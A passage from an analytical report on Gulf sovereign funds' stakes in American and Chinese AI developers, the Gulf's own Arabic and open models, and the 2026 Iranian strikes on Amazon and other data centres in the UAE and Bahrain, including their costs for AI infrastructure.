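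JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as a contest between two economic and political systems, in which the best model's quality is only one part. This fairly describes Chinese policy up to late 2026. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba can pursue AGI whether or not Beijing has made it a national goal, and a plan to put AI into every industry pays for many of the same chips and engineers. Officials could also change their minds quickly. One sign of a change would be an order to pool the country's best chips in a single project, but there was no public evidence of such an order by December 2026.

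## 2023 to 2026: Gulf money and models between the American and Chinese industries

Gulf governments have put far more money into foreign AI companies than into their own models. According to Alexander, the region's sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion in financial assets, and the six Gulf monarchies sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, or 13% of their economic output.

AI could absorb everything the Gulf funds own. In March 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey projected that the world might need $5.2 trillion of AI data centres by 2030, about as much as the funds' total assets. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than the Gulf's capital outflow over two years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases when it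 filed to go public in October 2026.

The funds can't put all their money into AI because they also have to save for future generations and pay for projects at home. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies, reports that state investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and the Qatar Investment Authority $4 billion, together about a third of the total.

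Gulf money matters most to the independent developers. Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for much of a data centre with profits from their other businesses, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have had to keep raising very large sums from investors. Few investors can provide such sums as quickly as a Gulf sovereign fund.

### The main stakes

The Gulf funds do not publish the size of individual investments, so the record comes from company announcements, stock-exchange filings and press reports. The table draws mainly on Alexander and on Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

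| Investor | Company or project | Date | Size | Votes or board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024 | $500 million | Reportedly no votes |
| MGX | OpenAI | From October 2024, most recently March 2026 | Not public | No seat announced |
| MGX | Anthropic | By February 2026; more in May and November | Paper gain of about $20 billion | No seat announced |
| MGX | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | December 2024 and January 2026 | Not public | No seat announced |
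| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | From September 2025 | Not public | No seat announced |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | From December 2024 | Not public | No seat announced |
| Humain | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Early 2026 | $3 billion for 1.2% of xAI | No seat announced |
| Kingdom Holding | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | From May 2024 | 0.34% of SpaceX, worth $6.8 billion in June 2026 | Class A shares |
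| Public Investment Fund, through a subsidiary | Mistral (France) | June 2024 | Not public | No seat announced |
| MGX, Kuwait Investment Authority and partners | Aligned Data Centers (US) | October 2025 | Whole company, at $40 billion | Shared control |
| MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral | Campus AI (France) | Announced in 2025 | Up to 3 GW planned | Joint venture |
| Qatar Investment Authority's company Qai, with Brookfield | Data centres in Qatar | December 2025 | $20 billion planned | Joint venture |

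Mubadala bought its shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the $500 million went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Alexander's estimate of a 5.3% stake seems too high, because it would value Anthropic at only $9.4 billion when other investors were valuing it at about $18 billion. A stake under 3% is more likely.

MGX probably contributed no more than a few billion dollars to OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) names it among the firms that led the round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That left $12 billion for everyone else. A week earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue,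 Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX was one of five leaders of a portion worth about $10 billion.

Saudi Arabia's main fund, the Public Investment Fund, has been more cautious than its reputation suggests. According to its filings with American regulators, it once had substantial holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft but has sold them. Its best-known stake in a frontier developer is held by Humain.

### What a minority stake buys

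So far, the stakes have mostly bought large gains on paper. MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion more than it had paid, at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026. The size of the stake is not public, but the listing documents allow a rough estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, which gives

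846.8 million ÷ 0.05 = about 16.9 billion shares,

and a market value of about $1.65 trillion. A gain of $20 billion is 1.2% of that, so MGX must own at least that much.

Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, became an AI investor almost by accident. It bought shares in Twitter in 2011 and later invested in xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to Kingdom Holding Company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026). Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026) reports that the stake gained nearly 53% in value after SpaceX went public in June. Fortune (2026) puts Alwaleed's total holding at 0.63% of SpaceX.

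Owning stakes in AI companies also brings Gulf investors business. Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI a few months before investing $3 billion in the company. The investment gave xAI capital and made Humain a part-owner of a customer for its Saudi data centres. In France, Mistral will have priority access to the computing power that it and MGX are building. At a technology conference in Doha in February 2026, the Qatar Investment Authority brought regional investors together with about 45 leading AI companies. One message reported from the meeting was that Silicon Valley now saw the Gulf funds as active partners rather than passive investors.

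Investment also earns goodwill in Washington. In 2025 American officials tied chip licences for the UAE to Emirati investment in the United States, and buying stakes in American AI companies fits that arrangement well.

The stakes seldom bring control, partly because of American law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if it comes with a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. It can also undo a purchase. In 2023 it made Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. A fund that asks only for a financial return avoids most of this scrutiny. In 2025 the White House was working on a faster review process that would probably help Gulf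 funds, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

The developers' own rules restrict investors' influence even further. Before Anthropic's listing, its board had seven seats. A trust with no financial stake in the company chose four directors, ordinary shareholders chose two (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela), and holders of voting preferred shares chose one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A fund that bought voting preferred shares could therefore help choose one of the seven directors.

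Since the listing, a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own has carried 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. If MGX holds the same kind of shares as the public, it has around 1% of the votes. The filing warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Their votes matter mainly if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share is then voted in the same proportions as the public shares. The trust still picks most of the board.

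OpenAI's investors are in a similar position because a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors. Humain's influence over xAI shrank within weeks, when its 1.2% stake in xAI became a much smaller stake in SpaceX, which Musk controls.

MGX owns 15% of TikTok's American arm, and an MGX executive holds one of the seven board seats. Washington forced ByteDance to separate the American arm from the rest of its business and approved of MGX as one of the new owners. No Gulf fund has publicly obtained a comparable seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

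An investor without votes can still influence a company that expects to need more money. The investor might ask for something before the next round, or the company might avoid offending it without being asked. Dario Amodei raised this possibility when Anthropic decided to take Gulf money.

### Amodei's note

In March 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund as an investor, citing national security, according to GZERO Media. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

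Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted Gulf investment mainly because of its scale. He thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He accepted that the money would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

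Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large training clusters in the Gulf. He still opposed the clusters because he thought authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. A purely financial investor would not have that control. This is close to Aschenbrenner's 2024 position, since his warnings about theft and seizure applied to clusters on Gulf territory, not to shares.

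Critics thought Anthropic was giving up its principles when they became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the note with the company's reputation for putting safety first. The Decoder recalled that Amodei had wanted democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Amodei expected to be accused of hypocrisy and replied that the company had never promised to refuse all Gulf investment.

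His own worry is harder to answer than the charge of hypocrisy. He wrote that the hope of raising money in future rounds could give investors some soft power over Anthropic, and that the largest sums might come only with conditions. He planned to find out how much the company could raise without conditions and to refuse any investor who demanded them. That plan depends on Anthropic being willing to turn down billions of dollars when, by his own account, going without them could mean losing its place at the frontier.

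Later events weaken the argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money. MGX took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 but did not lead it. The announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state fund, lists six co-leaders, none from the Gulf. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its public listing. By then the company could probably have done without Gulf money, though that does not prove that it could have in July 2025, when it was much smaller.

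The listing also showed how much an authoritarian government could gain. MGX, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the UAE's national security adviser, had made about $20 billion on paper. There is no public evidence that MGX or Qatar's fund has asked Anthropic for anything beyond a return. But outsiders would not necessarily know, because a company can hold back from a decision without anyone recording why.

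### Gulf money in Chinese AI

Gulf investors have also invested in Chinese developers. In May 2024 the Financial Times reported that Aramco's Prosperity7 had joined a $400 million funding round that valued Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, at about $3 billion. Prosperity7 was a minority investor, but Zhipu was one of China's leading model start-ups and had previously relied on Chinese funding.

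In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise China's military. The listing restricted what exporters could sell to Zhipu but did not stop anyone from owning its shares. A separate American rule, in force from the same month, limits investment in Chinese AI by American investors and the companies they control. It generally does not apply to a Saudi fund investing its own money.

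Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, bought into MiniMax as a cornerstone investor, agreeing before the sale to buy a fixed amount of shares and hold them for six months. Companies like to have cornerstone investors because their names reassure other investors. But the known Gulf investments in Chinese model developers are very small compared with those in American ones. MiniMax's whole offering raised only about $620 million, around a fifth of what Humain paid for its stake in xAI.

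The United States objected partly to the money itself, which could help a Chinese company buy chips and hire engineers. The larger concern was that a Gulf investor close to both industries could pass knowledge or hardware from one to the other. G42's ByteDance shares drew attention for this reason, and their reported transfer to Lunate let Abu Dhabi meet the American demand while keeping some of its Chinese investments.

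Saudi officials tried a similar approach. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a technology company owned by the Public Investment Fund, told Bloomberg that the Americans had so far asked it only to keep Chinese and American supply chains separate. He said Alat would divest if partnerships with China became a problem. Later that month Alat agreed to invest $2 billion in Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, which also sells AI servers.

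Fort and Mulani (2025) conclude in *AI Oases* that Saudi Arabia and the UAE publicly claim to be decoupling from China while keeping many ties to its technology industry. They interpret this as a hedge on which side will win the AI race. That is plausible, but a fund with billions of dollars in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and a small position in MiniMax is betting mostly on the United States while keeping some access to China's industry.

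### Models built in the Gulf

The Gulf states have also built their own models, and for a few months in 2023 one of these models was among the best available to download. The training compute figures in the table are estimates based on six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| Model | Builder | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
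| Falcon 40B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Jais (2023) | G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and Cerebras | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| ALLaM 7B (2024) | Saudi Data and AI Authority | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ |
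| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Think (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and G42 | 32 billion | 18 trillion, by Alibaba | 3.5 × 10²⁴, by Alibaba |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained the first Falcon models on Nvidia A100s that it rented from Amazon, up to 4,096 at a time. Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B each topped the public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts and tests them. In September 2023 Hugging Face placed Falcon 180B between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test. Fort and Mulani argue that publishing such models gave the UAE influence over other developers and helped it attract researchers.

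The institute stopped scaling up after Falcon 180B. Falcon-H1, its largest model of 2025, has fewer than a fifth as many parameters and took about the same amount of compute to train. It is a better model because training methods had improved and it was trained on far more text. But leading developers elsewhere had the same improvements and were also using much more compute.

Jais had a narrower purpose. Its builders wanted a good model for Arabic, but little of the text on the internet is in Arabic, so they mixed 116 billion Arabic tokens with a larger amount of English and computer code. They trained it in California on a supercomputer that the American chip company Cerebras had built for G42. *ArabicMMLU* (2024), by Koto and colleagues, several of them from the same university, tested 35 models on school exam questions in Arabic. The best Arabic-centred model, a later Jais with 30 billion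 parameters, got 62.3% right. GPT-4, a general model trained with far more compute, scored about 10 points higher.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority trained one version of its ALLaM model from scratch and made larger ones by continuing the training of Meta's Llama 2. Humain took over the project in 2025 and launched an Arabic chatbot that August, using a version with 34 billion parameters. In an early outside test, Omer Nacar gave the chatbot 23 prompts several times each and had other AI models grade the answers. The chatbot did well on formal Arabic and less well on dialects, but 23 prompts are too few to compare ALLaM reliably with the best general models.

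Qatar has Fanar, a set of Arabic models from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* explains the reasoning behind such projects: models trained mostly on American or Chinese text carry cultural assumptions that a government may not want in its schools. That is a sensible reason to build a model, but the model doesn't need to be at the frontier.

K2 Think caused more excitement abroad. The university released it in September 2025 as a small reasoning model that could match much larger ones in mathematics. It started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and trained it further to work through problems step by step. The public version ran on Cerebras hardware, which uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor and keeps the model's data next to the circuits that use it. This allowed K2 Think to produce about 2,000 tokens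 a second, many times faster than usual.

Researchers at ETH Zurich soon challenged the results. They found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests were also in the training data. They also objected that K2 Think's published scores were based on answers chosen from several attempts with help from another model, while its rivals had one attempt. In their own comparison, K2 Think was no better than other open models of similar size. It was still a capable model for its cost, but it did not show that Abu Dhabi had found a way around the need for compute.

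The university then reduced its dependence on Alibaba. In December 2025 it released K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch, and a month later it released a second version of K2 Think built on that model. K2-V2's training run was the largest in the table, but it used only about a fifth of the estimated compute for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, and about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the Biden administration had wanted to control model weights.

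By December 2026, Gulf-built models were no longer among the leaders in either open-weight models, where Moonshot was ahead, or closed ones, where American companies were. The strongest remaining reasons to use them are their Arabic capabilities and that the governments using them know how they were made.

### Chinese models and clouds in the Gulf

K2 Think also showed a limit of the American conditions on G42. The company had removed Huawei hardware and sold its Chinese shares, yet it helped to launch a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this. American chip rules apply to shipments, buyers and users, but anyone can download Qwen without permission from either government.

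Other Gulf organisations have adopted Chinese models more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-2025 that Aramco had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre. Aramco can afford any model on sale, so price alone does not explain the choice.

A more likely attraction is privacy. When a company sends questions to a model in someone else's cloud, the operator may keep records of them. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that a national oil company's questions could reveal its production forecasts, and a ministry's could show which crises it is preparing for. The CLOUD Act lets US courts and investigators demand records from American companies even if the server is in Riyadh. If Aramco runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, it can keep its questions from both Washington and Beijing.

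An organisation that trains a Chinese model on its own data and builds services around it will find it expensive to switch to another, though the same is true of an American model. Users also cannot tell from open weights how the developer trained the model or whether it will behave badly in rare situations. But the developer cannot withdraw a copy that a customer already has, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed model.

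Chinese cloud services differ in that the provider runs the machines. Huawei already had a cloud region in Riyadh when Alibaba opened another data centre in Dubai in 2025, and Tencent committed $150 million to cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, according to Mahajan, a doctoral researcher writing in the Indian magazine *The Week*. Mahajan argues that Washington may have secured the most advanced chips but has left open the market for ordinary government, health and city services, where free Chinese models are good enough.

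Part of that argument goes too far. Mahajan's main example is NEOM, a planned Saudi city where Huawei and the Chinese company SenseTime are supposed to supply surveillance and data systems. Most of NEOM has not been built, so it is weak evidence of present dependence. The telecoms networks are better evidence, because the main Saudi 5G network still uses Huawei equipment that would be expensive to replace.

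Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and Mahajan counts this pledge among the conditions for the American chips approved in November 2025. The pledge is narrower than what G42 did, because it binds one company and covers only purchases. It does not cover the telecoms operator STC, a partner of both Huawei and Alibaba, which has since formed a joint venture with Humain for up to 1 gigawatt of data centres. Saudi Arabia got the same number of chips as the UAE for a smaller concession. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether Washington is unwilling to press Riyadh as hard as it pressed Abu Dhabi, or finds it politically harder because the Saudi relationship is so large.

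### Building AGI or buying a share of it

No Gulf state appears to be making a serious attempt to build AGI itself. The UAE comes closest, with a university that can train a large model from scratch, a government institute with years of experience, and enough money to hire from abroad. But its known training runs grew by only about a third between 2023 and 2025, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations, while leading developers elsewhere increased theirs many times over.

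A shortage of chips explains some of this, but less than it once did. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could do the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in five days. The 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would need about a week. The experiments before the final run would take several times as long, and deliveries were slow. Still, a government determined to build a frontier model could reserve most of those chips for a single team for a few months. There is no public sign that Abu Dhabi has done this, and G42 has described its data centres mainly as serving other companies and their customers.

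The supply of skilled people is a tighter limit. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together have about 1% of the world's AI workforce, and the researchers who know how to train the best models can earn fortunes in California without moving. A latecomer would have to attract a few hundred of them at once. Buying shares in the companies that already employ them is easier and has so far been very profitable.

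MGX also invests more like a shareholder than a competitor. It owns parts of three rival frontier developers, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). We would expect such an even spread from a fund that thinks someone else will build AGI but does not know who, rather than from one that believes it knows how to build AGI itself. MGX has also closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments and bought data centres that any successful developer might rent.

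The Gulf's own models make sense as insurance, even if they are not frontier models. They give ministries an Arabic system they control, and building them trains local engineers and preserves the region's ability to do more if foreign suppliers cut it off.

The value of a share in AGI is uncertain. If AGI is an ordinary, very profitable product, the funds will make a great deal of money. If it gives decisive military or economic power to whoever runs it, a minority shareholder has no right to use it, and the US government could restrict foreign access whatever the shareholders wanted. In that case, a 1% stake in Anthropic would not help Abu Dhabi much, but physical control of the machines might help. The data centres on Gulf soil could therefore matter more to its rulers than the shares.

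## 2026: the Iran war and the state of Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against the Gulf monarchies that host American forces, and on 1 March it began hitting American data centres there. The first it damaged were ordinary Amazon cloud facilities, not the much larger AI sites that G42 and Humain were planning. But the strikes weakened the best argument for building AI sites in the Gulf, that a company could get one running there sooner than almost anywhere else.

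### What Amazon reported and what Iran claimed

Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and named drones only on 2 March, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly, and one had struck close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting did further harm. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon was already warning of a long recovery.

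Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work. The claim is consistent with Amazon's account, since a drone aimed at a building can land beside it.

Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, though The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) does not confirm a direct hit. In April the disruption spread to a second part of Amazon's Bahrain network and took all of it offline. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack in Bahrain to 30 April, but Amazon had reported damage there eight weeks earlier.

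Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. Alexander, writing that month, thought the campus was in an industrial zone outside Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, places it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. The report mentions no strike on the campus.

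A ceasefire collapsed in July, and on 21 July Iranian missiles hit Amazon in Bahrain again. Amazon said much less about this attack than about the ones in March, and declined to comment to CNN. Iranian state media claimed to have "destroyed" the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Satellite images showed extensive damage, though not necessarily total destruction. The United States had also attacked a data centre in Iran, and by early August CNN counted at least five data centres that the two countries had hit between them.

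### What was still offline in the autumn

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should lose nothing if one of them fails. This protects well against fires and power cuts, but much less against an enemy that can strike several zones in the same small country.

On 15 September Amazon said that it could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region. It explained that the damage had spread over multiple zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). In the UAE, Amazon had lost one of its three zones and was still working on the other two. Amazon had nine zones in the Middle East (Cabral, 2026, *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network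 knocked out*), and it had given up on the data in four of them, three in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

Most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, some using backups. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reported that the damaged sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline more than six months after the first attack. Amazon promised news about its UAE services "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no reopening date for either.

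An AI developer could protect its model weights from this kind of loss by keeping copies in another country. The chips are harder to protect. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 35,000 GB300s in a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $1.4 billion, and replacements might take months to arrive.

### Why Iran attacked data centres

Data centres are easy targets for a country with cheap drones because they are large, expensive and impossible to move. The head of Constellation Energy, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East against a $5,000 drone. After two direct hits in the UAE, Amazon lost the data in one zone but not its whole network there, so the question overstates what one drone can do. But an attack can drive customers away without destroying the data centre.

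Data centres are also closely tied to American companies. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike. The owners that CNN names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, are all American.

Iran also gave a military reason for the July attack, saying it had struck Amazon again because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but that doesn't show that the Bahrain site served the armed forces. Outsiders can't easily check, because one data centre can hold both a bank's records and an army's. Iran could make the same argument about Stargate UAE, which Oracle is to help operate.

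Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, which it says treated investment in the data centres as a test of loyalty and then gave them a military use. The closer ties to American suppliers that the Gulf states accepted in 2025 probably made their data centres more attractive targets for Iran. But Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, so a data centre full of Huawei equipment would not necessarily have been safe.

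### How the war removes the UAE's advantage

Data centres were probably never much cheaper in the UAE than in the United States. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the two countries and finds similar totals. Energy is cheaper in the United States, while construction costs less in the UAE. The comparison leaves out the time needed to connect a large site to the grid, where the UAE seemed to have its advantage.

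*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that before the war a project in the UAE took about 22 months to go from approval to first operation, compared with 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. The study used these times in a financial model of ten countries. It argues that democracies should host most of the world's AI compute, but its model still ranked the UAE first.

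The model estimates what a 100-megawatt data centre is worth over its lifetime. It takes 12 years of revenue, subtracts the costs, and adds a final value of eight times average yearly earnings. It discounts later income by about 6% a year. The result is about $10 billion for an American site.

Delay is expensive because a full data centre of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month at first, and its chips lose rental value as newer ones come out. A year's delay costs an American site $543 million, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million.

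The study then tests how two kinds of war would affect the UAE. In the table, non-IT costs cover buildings, power systems, cooling and everything else except the computing equipment.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT costs | War insurance, share of capital cost per year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
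| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The short war lowers the UAE's result by 5.2 percentage points, partly through delay. By a rough calculation, a six-month delay costs an American site $353 million, or 3.5% of its $10 billion value. If the loss is similar in the UAE, the delay alone is enough to eliminate its lead.

The other two effects depend on what the data centre costs to build. Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, which would make 100 megawatts about $3 billion. Insurance at 0.5% is then $15 million a year, or about $126 million over 12 years after discounting. If non-IT items make up 30% of the building cost, a 10% rise adds $90 million. As shares of $10 billion, the three losses are

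3.5 + 1.3 + 0.9 = 5.7 percentage points,

which is close to the model's 5.2. More than half comes from the delay.

In the long war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. An analysis in Just Security, partly by the same researchers, calls the assumptions for the short war relatively conservative. They do look mild beside an estimate, cited in the Carnegie study, that war insurance in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold to $5 million for $100 million of cover, ten times the rate in the short-war scenario. If that is an annual price, insuring a $3 billion site in full would cost $150 million a year, and within three years the premiums would exceed the cost of the delay. Premiums should fall when the fighting stops, and an owner can choose to insure only part of a site. But the Carnegie study came out in June, before the ceasefire collapsed.

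The model's starting point is also uncertain. The 22-month estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's forecast for the unfinished Stargate UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. A two-month lead is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

The model also assumes that data centres earn the same revenue everywhere. After the attacks, customers may want a discount for keeping their work in the Gulf. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%. If a price cut lowers value in the same proportion, a 2% cut would reduce the value of a UAE data centre by about 3.4%, almost the UAE's entire pre-war lead.

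### Alexander's case for the Gulf

Alexander had nearly finished his optimistic paper on Gulf AI when the war began. He added a section on the conflict and published the paper in April, still expecting the region to remain prominent in AI. His main reasons were the Gulf's committed rulers, large funds, cheap energy and international partners, all of which it still had after the drone attacks.

His strongest point is about money. Sovereign wealth funds receive dividends and sell assets every year, so they can keep investing even if the war strains government budgets. A long period of high oil prices might even leave some Gulf governments richer. Just Security also expects the Gulf states to keep AI a high priority.

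But the funds can invest anywhere. MGX recently expanded its commitment to a data centre near Paris, and such projects become more attractive if building at home is slow and dangerous. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger for the Gulf states as investors than as hosts of data centres. He also made it before the July attack and before Amazon admitted that some customers' data was permanently lost.

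Skilled workers can also leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and more than 90% in Israel. Even in Israel, many technology workers have asked their employers to move them abroad in recent years. The UAE has fewer local people who could replace specialists who leave.

How much this matters depends largely on how long the fighting lasts. After a short war, a fund with patient owners could accept a slightly lower return, and building in the UAE might still be faster than in most of Europe. If attacks resume every few months, a company would have to plan for losing the site, and cheap energy would not make up for that risk.

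### Stargate UAE and the 5-gigawatt campus

Construction of Stargate UAE continued through the war. Just Security reports that satellite images showed progress at the site, though the fighting had almost certainly slowed it. Attacks on ports delayed materials, and skilled workers became harder to attract. As of September, the first 200 megawatts were still due to start running by the end of 2026. Before the war, Epoch AI's central forecast was that the project's first full phase would be finished in January 2028.

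The rest of the campus may look very different from the plan Trump saw in 2025. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They might put some buildings underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and east. According to The Straits Times, G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details.

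Spreading the sites out would make it harder for Iran to knock out the whole project in one attack. It would have little effect on running finished models, since different sites can serve different users. Training one very large model is harder to split across sites, but a single site could still hold a 1-gigawatt cluster, so the new plan would not rule out frontier training.

Protecting data centres is probably affordable if it doesn't take too long. Computing equipment makes up about 70–80% of a data centre's cost, so even a large increase in building costs has a limited effect on the total. Delays from digging tunnels and connecting several sites to the grid could cost much more. An insurance executive told CNN that little can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones. Concrete might stop a small drone, but in July the Bahrain site faced missiles. Reuters could not find out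 how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the campus, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2025 Emirati and American officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant, with plans to eventually use a fifth of the 5 gigawatts. OpenAI did not answer the Journal's questions, but had told Reuters a few days earlier that it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure.

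Both reports can be true, because G42 can build without a signed lease. Until OpenAI signs, the Emirati side carries more of the risk, since OpenAI can still wait to see whether the war ends, ask for a lower price or take less space. OpenAI may have waited because of the war, for commercial reasons, or both.

### Humain's smaller start

Saudi Arabia's data-centre plans have progressed slowly for reasons that have less to do with Iran. The known strikes on Amazon data centres were in the UAE and Bahrain. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about using AI than about training new models. Some government services reportedly run on Humain's first Blackwell chips. But on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, the company's executives gave few details of how they would carry out their plans, and some listeners mocked them online.

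Humain plans to build 84 megawatts of data centre capacity in the near term. It has lined up its first outside customer, $667 million in loans, chips for 25 megawatts and a grid connection for 1 gigawatt. At about 2.9 kilowatts a chip, 25 megawatts is enough for roughly 9,000 GB300s, and 84 megawatts for about 29,000. Both are below the 35,000 chips that Washington approved in November 2025, so export licences should not be the main obstacle to this first stage.

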